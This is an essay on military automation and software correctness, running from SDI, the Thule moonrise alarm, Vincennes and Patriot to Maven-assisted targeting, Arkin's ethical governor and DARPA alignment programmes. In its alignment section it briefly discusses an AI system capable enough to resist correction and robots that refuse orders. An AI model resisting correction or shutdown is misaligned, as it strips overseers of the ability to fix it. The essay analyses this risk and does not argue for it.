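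The Eastport design therefore meets Parnas's objection about complexity and part of his objection about testing, but does little about specification. Parnas judged the system by Reagan's promise, which required Americans to be sure it would work. The panel had a more modest goal, a defence good enough that no Soviet planner could be reasonably sure an attack would succeed. An untested system might achieve that, since the planner could not test it either.

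### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who discussed the alarm doubted it because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The alarm was false. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon, a possibility the designers had not allowed for.

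Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox, used this incident in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) to explain what a mathematical proof can establish about a program. He wrote the paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war that opened on the day Parnas resigned. To prove a program correct, programmers first write a specification, a formal statement of what the program should achieve. They then prove that any machine following the program will satisfy the specification. Smith thought "correctness" was a misleading name for this and preferred "relative consistency", because the proof compares two descriptions written by people with each other, not with the world.

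His example was a program that splits a number C into two factors, with a specification that requires only that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification. The programmer wanted 2 and 7, so adds a rule that neither number may be 1. The next version could return −1 and −14. At Thule, proving that the program met its specification would not have prevented the alarm, because designers who left the moon out of the program would have left it out of the specification too.

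Smith made the same objection to simulation, which the Eastport group wanted to use extensively. A simulated attack contains only what its designers thought to include. The group recognised the problem and wanted several simulators, independent checks on their realism, and tests that fed simulated data to real satellites. These measures would catch many faults, but probably not one caused by an assumption everybody shared.

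Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, reached a similar conclusion from accidents. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that almost all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

Smith did not think it was enough to have a person make the final decision, as in the Thule incident of 1960. People, like machines, reason from simplified pictures of the world, and someone with only a few seconds to decide may do no better than a machine. The officers in 1960 had time to talk, and they knew about Khrushchev's visit, which the radar could not detect. Smith therefore suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons down.

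### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Smith belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that computer scientists in Palo Alto had started in 1981 out of concern about nuclear war. In 1984 he, Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman published a critique of Strategic Computing on behalf of CPSR. Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox who studied how people use machines, later joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons.

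John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought the critics of missile defence were overreaching. In his July notes, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he replied to Parnas and CPSR that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. In a letter that month, McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to support a political cause.

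McCarthy was right that Parnas had not proved that anything was impossible. Parnas argued from experience, and some of that experience is now out of date. The proofs he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines, while Smith cited an estimate of at least 10 million lines for missile defence. Researchers have since verified much larger programs. But every proof still needs a specification, and McCarthy's point about verification leaves open how anyone could have written a reliable specification for an attack that the enemy could redesign.

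### Failures that allow no second attempt

Some alignment researchers make an argument much like Parnas's. In a 2022 essay, "AGI Ruin", Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would leave no one able to correct it. Parnas and Yudkowsky both argue that engineers normally learn from failures, but that the most important failure would come too late to learn from, and earlier tests may not resemble the real event.

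The line between testing and real use is clearer for missile defence than for AI. Missile defence would have faced its first real test in a war, and everybody would have known when that was. AI developers release systems to millions of people, find faults and correct them, which is how Parnas thought software became reliable. If dangerous systems develop gradually from ones that people can safely correct, developers may get many useful attempts. But if an important change appears only once a system is capable enough to resist correction, experience with weaker systems could mislead developers. Parnas did not have to consider that possibility, because missile defence software would not have resisted repair.

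Yudkowsky's essay does not cite Parnas, but Smith's paper has a documented link to alignment research. *The Moonrise Problem*, a post on an alignment forum, quotes the paper at length and uses the Thule alarm as a test case for safe AI. The writer thanks two people for pointing out the paper, so it was apparently not standard reading in the field. The link is also to a critic of military computing rather than to the military's own research, and it concerns faulty specifications rather than the lack of a second attempt.

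The post is about whether anyone could prove that a warning system would cope with a moonrise its designers had not foreseen. Training the system on labelled examples of nuclear war would not work, because there are almost no real ones and invented ones would leave out the same things a specification would. The post's alternative is a hypothetical AI system that learns to predict many kinds of real data, from radar readings to newspaper headlines. Researchers would look inside it for whatever represents the start of a nuclear exchange, then try to prove that this representation matches what people mean by the phrase.

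Nobody yet has the mathematics for such a proof. The post also assumes that the system predicts well in unfamiliar conditions, and failure to do so was much of what went wrong at Thule. It acknowledges that the human concept might stop fitting the world, as "car" and "truck" would if manufacturers began to sell every kind of vehicle in between. In that case the system should report an error and call in a person, who would need enough time to work out what was happening.

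## Operators who supervise automated weapons: Vincennes, Patriot and Maven

People were formally in control in each of the following three cases. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard, although the ship's computers had tracked the airliner correctly. The crew had a few minutes to decide, whereas the officers who doubted the radar at Thule in 1960 had time to talk it over. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft after their software reported incoming missiles. In February 2026, a strike hit an Iranian school during a campaign in which the United States used AI to help choose targets.

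### What the Vincennes knew

Aegis, the ship's combat system, tracks many aircraft at once by radar and displays the results. It could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had to judge that. Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's reports:

| | Aegis data | Crew's reports |
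|---|---|---|
| Altitude at firing | About 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside its air corridor | Off the usual airliner track, moving to attack |

The F-14 report came about three minutes after the airliner took off. A sailor saw a military code on an indicator that picks up transponder replies from an area the operator selects. The area does not move with the aircraft, and the sailor had left it for almost 90 seconds over Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. The weather that morning could have allowed a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there to reach the ship. The main computers never linked the code to the airliner.

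The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the petty officer who made them had a console that should have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Some of the crew's memories came from after the event. The airliner did descend through 7,800 feet, but only 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

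Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. During that time the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and it turned so sharply that books fell off the desks. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, so he relied on an air-warfare officer, who relied on the petty officer. The air-warfare officer could have checked a nearby console, but told the inquiry, "I had no reason to doubt them."

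Some people doubted the F-14 report. One officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged this with a raised hand. A sailor on the nearby frigate USS Sides remembered that two of the crew had identified an Iranian civil flight and told an officer, but the officer did not remember hearing it.

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this report alone determined Rogers's decision to fire. He noted that the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings, and that even a climbing aircraft could attack. Fogarty concluded that Rogers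 might not have fired if the computer's data had been his only source of information. That seems fair, since the data showed neither an F-14 nor a descent.

The Vincennes is a poor example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The crew's acceptance of a stray transponder code fits that description, but they mostly believed one another when the machine had better information. Requiring approval did not help because the person approving had received a false account of what the machine showed.

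### Two aircraft over Iraq

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected during a nuclear attack would have been hostile, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

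On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the battery's crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they did, killing both people aboard the Tornado. A British inquiry published in 2004 found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

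Commanders then wanted to check each target again before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, but they left the engagement software in automatic mode. On 2 April radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the impact killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

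The extra approval step had given someone the power to launch without making clear that "ready" meant "fire". An Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft by radio had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Communication links were also weak, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

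With those numbers, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong, and an operator who knew the system was 99.99 per cent accurate on friendly aircraft might never suspect it.

The board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine enemy missiles caused damage or loss of life. More control can also make Patriot less effective. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot launch. There were no more missiles to stop, but Hawley says the requirement in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile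 often arrives before anyone can get permission.

### Hawley's diagnosis

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. When the Army asked why the shootdowns had happened, Hawley gave the officer who had led its inquiry a 1992 paper that warned against relying on the automatic mode. A technical specialist on the inquiry said the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Because it was written before the shootdowns, the paper is more convincing than most explanations from people who say they foresaw an accident.

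Hawley mainly argues that automation changes the operator's job from fighting an air battle to watching a computer fight one. A commander described the new job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators have less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. In that minute of panic, they must notice that something is wrong, work out what is happening and decide whether to overrule a system that is usually right. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they get little practice for this.

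After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army shortened Patriot training and used less experienced crews, apparently assuming that a more automated system needed less skill. Its own board later criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. A crew could therefore pass every test by following the procedure, without ever practising deciding when the software was wrong.

Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. Pentagon policy required "positive human control" of such systems, but Hawley found that developers could claim to have met this vague requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. (The nuclear rule called positive control is much stricter.)

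Hawley's proposed remedies include difficult practice cases, crews who stay in the job long enough to become experts, and trust that grows with experience of a system's limits. The Army began teaching operators to question Patriot's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. Crews still made similar mistakes in later tests, especially when events departed from the script, which suggests that the problem was not limited to the 2003 crews.

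Hawley does not want people to approve every action the system takes, because if dozens of missiles arrive together, operators who trust the automation too little may hold it back until the defence fails. He also doubts that training can make people reliable supervisors of a complex automated system, so the Defense Science Board's call for more operator control has been only partly met.

### Experiments on automation bias

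Laboratory studies show how easily people stop checking instruments when a computer helps them. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and two colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, about 65 per cent followed the advice even though the other instruments were accurate and in view.

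Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting in "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024), with 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants first identified an aircraft as belonging to their own side or an adversary. Some then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The experimenters varied how thoroughly tested or competent they said the adviser was, and recorded whether participants changed their answers.

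People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. People's reliance on advice also depended on their confidence in their own judgement, the difficulty of the task and how the adviser was described.

A short introduction to an AI system could therefore make its operators worse supervisors, by teaching them enough to trust it but not enough to see its limits. This fits Hawley's account of Patriot training. However, Horowitz and Kahn randomly assigned the advice, not people's knowledge of AI, so something else about the knowledgeable participants may explain their answers. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, whereas a Patriot crew has habits formed over years, works within a chain of command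 and may be facing an incoming missile.

Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita looked at organisations in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its three case studies cover Tesla drivers, the different cockpit designs of Airbus and Boeing, and the Army's use of Patriot and the Navy's use of Aegis. Both weapons can engage targets with a great deal of automation. The study argues that the Army leaned towards letting the automation run, while the Navy built its doctrine and training around human control, so similar technology carried different risks.

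The comparison shows that an organisation can choose how much to rely on a machine it already owns. But it includes no accident rates, and it cannot separate the effect of doctrine from the effect of circumstances, since few ships have had to pick out nine missiles from 41,000 friendly flights. The Navy's approach does not always prevent friendly fire either. In December 2024, a month after the study appeared, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived.

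### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted messages and other data to help staff choose what to attack. It does not fire weapons. According to senior US officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the Pentagon used it to identify priority targets and help select weapons for them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month. Accounts of the first day sometimes confuse attacks with the options Maven suggested. The figure of more than 1,000 in NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* refers to strike options that Maven produced.

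A thousand targets in a day is about 42 an hour. If the targets were all new, spending an hour carefully checking each one would take 42 teams working around the clock. Planners had probably examined many of them before the war, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on a particular strike.

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's count of 157 deaths, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. Many of the dead were children. The Associated Press (2026) reported that at least one US missile had hit the school and that the administration had not directly accepted blame. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school shared a block with buildings used by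 the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and that its site had once been part of the navy's base.

The explanation of the mistake comes mainly from unnamed officials. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the military's systems did not share data. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven among the reported findings of an unreleased Pentagon review. Its headline overstates the system's role, since reliance on Maven is only one of several causes listed.

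Reports differ on AI's role. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Both accounts could be true if Maven worked as designed but made a wrong recommendation because it relied on an old record that nobody had corrected.

The official findings could settle some of this, but the Pentagon had still not released them by late November. It began its investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes pressure from Congress in July. Outsiders do not know who approved the strike, how long they took or what they saw on the screen.

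If the press reports are right, the error in Minab came from an old label on a building. Software that recognised every object in a photograph could still have repeated it, so an older criticism of Maven, that it identifies objects less accurately than human analysts, does not explain the error well. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the analysts.

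### What an approval step can catch

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and ten of them are wrong. If reviewers check each target against an independent source and catch nine errors in ten, one wrong target remains. If they check only the record that caused the system's errors, all ten may remain, even though a person approved every strike. If faster software raises the number of targets to 13,000 with the same error rate, reviewers who use independent sources will still miss 13 of the 130 errors.

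Approval therefore adds safety when the person approving can get information the system lacks and has time to act on it. The 2019 note about the Minab school and the Vincennes officer's suspicion of a commercial flight were both information of this kind. Reviewers also have to know what their approval will do, and the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready did not. They need to be able to refuse without seeming to obstruct the mission, and waiting has to be reasonably safe. Delay would have saved the Tornado, but if the missile had been real, a battery could have lost its radar.

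Without these conditions, an approval step mainly records who was responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that responsibility for lawful use of an AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. This is sensible as law, because software can't be put on trial. But the chain of command includes the people who set the pace of strikes, cut the staff and chose the training, and an inquiry that examines only the operator leaves those decisions unchanged.

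Leaders can also fix the equipment without punishing anyone. After the Vincennes inquiry, Crist sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense withdrew on Crowe's advice. Crowe also recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would have helped future captains more than censuring the officer.

### How AI safety writers use the cases

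Writing on AI safety cites these military failures. The CSET study uses Patriot and Aegis to argue that a human in the loop cannot prevent every AI accident. CSET itself has ties to the AI safety field through Jason Matheny, now RAND's president, who founded it in 2019, and Open Philanthropy, whose grant provided most of the initial funding. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as precedents for AI weapons. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service, so the Pentagon should certify designs before it awards a contract.

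Hawley's evidence supports only part of that argument. Patriot's design gave operators few points at which to influence an automatic engagement, and training could not fully make up for this. But certifying the design would not have prevented the Army's decisions, after the system was in service, to use the automatic mode, shorten the training and reassign people before they became experts.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues, reaches similar conclusions from the same theory. It uses Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are almost inevitable in complex systems, and research on organisations that avoid them. Hawley had applied both to Patriot six years earlier. Since Perrow is a common source, the overlap does not show that Hendrycks and his colleagues learned anything from Patriot.

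The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, already lists the Minab strike as a failure of AI system safety and names AI as the main cause. But on the evidence published so far, the cause could equally be that people relied on an uncorrected record.

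## Attempts to give military machines rules and human values

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to overrule the Patriot system's software. If people cannot reliably catch a weapon's mistakes that quickly, engineers could try to build some of the judgement into the weapon. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried this with funding from the US Army Research Office. The project began in 2006 and ended with a final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009).

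The best-known product of Arkin's research was the "ethical governor", software that checks a robot's decision to fire before it reaches the weapon. He named it after the governor that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of such systems, reports that researchers generally credit Arkin's team with the first machine that reasons explicitly about ethics.

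### How the governor works

Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008) explained that Arkin started from the set of all lethal responses a robot could make. The laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that tell troops when they may use force, permit only some of these. When the robot's control software proposes a lethal response, Arkin's governor allows it only if it belongs to the permitted subset. Otherwise the governor substitutes the "null response", so the robot does not fire, and reports to the operator which rule prevented it.

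The governor tests each proposed response against a set of constraints, because nobody could list every permitted response in advance. Someone must first authorise lethal force and accept responsibility for it. The robot's perception software assigns each object a class, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty, which must exceed a threshold set before the mission. The governor then checks the prohibitions and blocks the shot if it would violate any of them. Finally, it checks for an obligation to fire, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot does not fire, even if shooting would be legal.

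If a proposal passes these tests, a collateral-damage step chooses the weapon. The software starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards points that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least "carnage", an estimate of casualties and damaged buildings. A table then sets how much harm is allowed based on the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. A rating of 2 justifies only low collateral damage, while a 5 justifies even high damage. If the harm is too great, the software tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, the robot does not fire.

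The operator can override the governor, and *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, examines the consequences. Each constraint has a plain-language explanation and a flag that can mark it as overridden, but changing the permanent rules that encode the laws of war requires two people. An override makes sense if the governor has mistaken a barn for a hospital while troops are under fire. But it also returns the final decision to soldiers, and Arkin built the governor because he was concerned about their judgement under stress.

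### A funeral and a taxi

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone whose control software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone identified a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The software recorded that the soldiers were near a cultural landmark, the cemetery. Attacking them there would have violated a prohibition, so the governor blocked the attack.

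In another scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition ruled out an attack altogether, and the mission's rules required the drone to engage convoys. The prototype used invented figures that gave a Hellfire missile a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy and a 500-pound bomb a 90 per cent chance. The software rejected release points that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both. It then allowed the drone to drop the bomb, although this might kill the people in the taxi.

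The scenarios showed that the software could apply rules to facts it already had, but they did not test whether a drone could establish those facts. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption.

The funeral also shows how much depends on a rule's wording. The written rule forbids attacks on cultural property, but the software version forbids attacks on anything near it. An enemy who knew this could park tanks beside a graveyard. The mourners were safe only because of where they stood, since none of the constraints the team listed for the test mentions funerals. Brian Cantwell Smith described this gap between specification and intention in 1985.

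### Would a robot behave better than a soldier?

Arkin claimed that a machine could behave more ethically in war than people do, but did not expect it to be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield", according to a passage quoted in course slides from Tufts University. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait until a target is confirmed. It also feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. Routledge, which published Arkin's book on the subject, advertises it as showing the first steps towards robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity".

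Three of the main critics, Noel Sharkey, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, argued that robots could not reliably recognise civilians. The law mostly defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant and leaves the rest to common sense, so better cameras would not be enough. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that even people find it very hard to tell civilians from fighters who do not wear uniforms.

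Arkin replied that the robot could hold its fire below the certainty threshold, or move closer for a better look, and that armies should use it only in narrow situations. This works if the robot can detect its own uncertainty. If it misidentifies an object with high certainty, the identification passes the threshold, and the governor then applies the correct rules to a misidentified object.

Sharkey also distinguished an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that cause the least harm, which Arkin's search does. The hard problem is deciding whether the target is worth that harm. Arkin's governor takes that decision from a table that people had filled in before the drone saw the taxi. Commanders already set such limits in advance, as a defender could point out, but the machine is then enforcing someone's earlier judgement rather than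 making its own. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) suggests that an autonomous weapon could instead derive the weights itself from simulations. This would fit them to the situation, but nobody would have decided beforehand how much a taxi passenger's life should count.

The philosopher Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime by a truly autonomous weapon, because the programmer and the commander could not control what it did and the machine could not be punished. In response, Arkin proposed a "responsibility advisor", which makes the operator explicitly accept responsibility before the mission. Investigators would then know who had accepted responsibility, but few people can predict what such a system will do, so the operator may be blamed for actions they had little control over, a position Elish calls a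 moral crumple zone.

The philosopher Asaro objected in 2012 that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill. He would object even to a robot with a better record than soldiers, so evidence about performance would not answer his objection. Such evidence could settle much of the dispute between Arkin and Sharkey, since better sensors and fair trials might show that robots harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. Arkin later supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet the human standard, which was reasonable because his evidence came from simulations.

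### The Navy's grant for moral competence

The governor could only block what another program proposed. *Humanitarian Algorithms*, a critique from 2014, criticized the governor because it could not learn and depended entirely on people to adjust it. The Office of Naval Research had earlier paid for a survey of military robot ethics by Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008). In 2014 it funded a more ambitious project, giving $7.5 million over five years to researchers at Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and other universities to work out what human moral competence consists of and then how to build something like it in robots.

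Matthias Scheutz of Tufts, who led the project, gave the example of a robot medic carrying urgently needed medicine to a field hospital. On the way it meets a marine with a broken leg. The robot has to decide whether to stop, and whether it may cause pain by straightening the leg. A list of prohibitions would not help much, because delivering the medicine and treating the marine are both good.

In 2015 Bertram Malle of Brown, one of the project's investigators, and colleagues asked people about a runaway mining train that would kill four miners unless a human or robot diverted it towards one. People were more likely to expect a robot than a human to sacrifice the one, and they blamed a robot more for doing nothing. If that holds more generally, copying human morality might not be enough, because a robot that behaved exactly as a good person would could still disappoint people.

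Scheutz's laboratory also worked on robots that refuse orders. In one demonstration, a small robot would not walk off the edge of a table until the experimenter promised to catch it. Refusing harmful orders is useful, but a corrigible robot must still obey an order to shut down.

### Matching a medic

DARPA's In the Moment programme focused on decisions about which experts disagree, so its designers did not try to define the right answer. According to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), the idea came from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so researchers judge an algorithm by whether its line falls within the range of the experts' lines. In the Moment would do the same for triage, the sorting of casualties by priority. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because radiologists disagree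 about where a real edge lies, while medics who disagree about whom to save may be disagreeing about values.

The contractors described a medic's outlook using a few "decision-maker attributes". In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 scenarios to test six of them: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, staying with current patients, utilitarianism (saving the most people) and moral desert (favouring patients who behaved well). Each answer had a label, such as high or low fairness. The researchers gave a language model a target and measured its alignment accuracy on each attribute as the share of its answers whose labels matched that target. They averaged these scores across the six attributes.

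One scenario has six casualties, an experienced medic and an inexperienced assistant. If the two treat everybody together, all six casualties have a moderate chance of survival. If they divide the patients, three have a high chance and three a low one. The researchers labelled dividing the patients as more risk-averse. If the chances are 50 per cent for everybody when treated together, and 80 and 20 per cent when divided, both choices save three people on average. The variance in the number saved is 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 for treating everybody together and 6 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.96 for dividing the patients, so the label is defensible.

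A model with a high risk-aversion target gave the matching answer, but for a poor reason. Its explanation was that treating everyone together would probably lower the overall survival rate, which is not stated in the scenario. The answer still receives full marks for alignment accuracy, which scores only the choice.

Hu and colleagues tested four small open models. In the table, "Prompt" means they described the target attribute in the model's instructions. "Voting" means they also had the model answer five times with the target attribute and five times with its opposite, and counted each answer given for the opposite as a vote against that answer.

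| Model | No target, high / low | Prompt, high / low | Prompt and voting, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 60.6 / 39.4% | 58.3 / 38.6% | 46.5 / 48.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.5 / 45.5% | 73.0 / 64.2% | 80.5 / 84.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 54.9 / 45.1% | 68.9 / 54.8% | 75.0 / 75.4% |
| Llama2-13B | 49.4 / 50.6% | 79.6 / 76.1% | 83.0 / 86.4% |

A model with no target gives the same answer whichever way it is scored, so its two scores add up to 100. Three of the four models improved a great deal when they had a target. The voting worked because of the votes against, since five votes for the target alone left Llama2-13B's scores about the same.

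These scores rest on few questions. Only three scenarios tested protocol and 21 tested utilitarianism, yet both attributes count equally, so one protocol question affects the average seven times as much as one utilitarianism question. In later tests, larger models did not clearly do better. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, used prompts without voting, and a model with 70 billion parameters scored 74.1 per cent, against 75.0 per cent for one with 7 billion. In one of their examples, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The model first chose to treat the thief, whose injuries were worse. When given a target of high moral desert, it chose the person who had tried to stop the thief.

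A person has several attributes at once, so matching a single label is not enough to match a person. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to match several attributes together. A language model scores every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, and a simple formula picks the option closest to the target profile. If a medic scores 0.8 on moral desert and 0.1 on risk aversion, an option at (0.9, 0.2) is 0.14 away and one at (0.2, 0.1) is 0.6 away, so the formula picks the first. The model scores the options but the formula makes the final choice, which makes it easier to see where a decision came from.

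### What the medics trusted

The programme's evaluators tested this on 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions by algorithms that matched them well, matched them badly or had no alignment target. Participants trusted an algorithm more if its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so resemblance accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either the matched algorithm or the one without a target, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time. Because they could not refuse to delegate, this clear preference does not show that they would have chosen to delegate to either algorithm.

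Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, hoped that an alignment score would help to establish appropriate trust. But people may trust a system because it shares their faults. One attribute in the evaluation was how far a medic favours patients from their own unit. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so an algorithm that matched a medic with a strong preference for comrades could break the law, and that medic might trust it more for sharing that preference. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, from the alignment literature, argues that the case for delegating also depends on the accuracy of the system's beliefs and on its abilities, and a medic's sense of shared values is little evidence of either.

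British researchers ran a related trial with DARPA in which participants learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*. The contractor Kitware is extending the approach to cyber security, as it explains in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*.

### Scoring the ethics of a weapon

DARPA's ASIMOV programme, which invited proposals in January 2024, aims to measure machines rather than build them. It is named after Isaac Asimov, whose stories explore how simple laws for robots go wrong. DARPA awarded seven contracts to develop tests of how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous weapon handles it (DARPA, 2024). The standard is "military operational values", which include following the commander's intent. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know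 if what we're trying to do is even possible."

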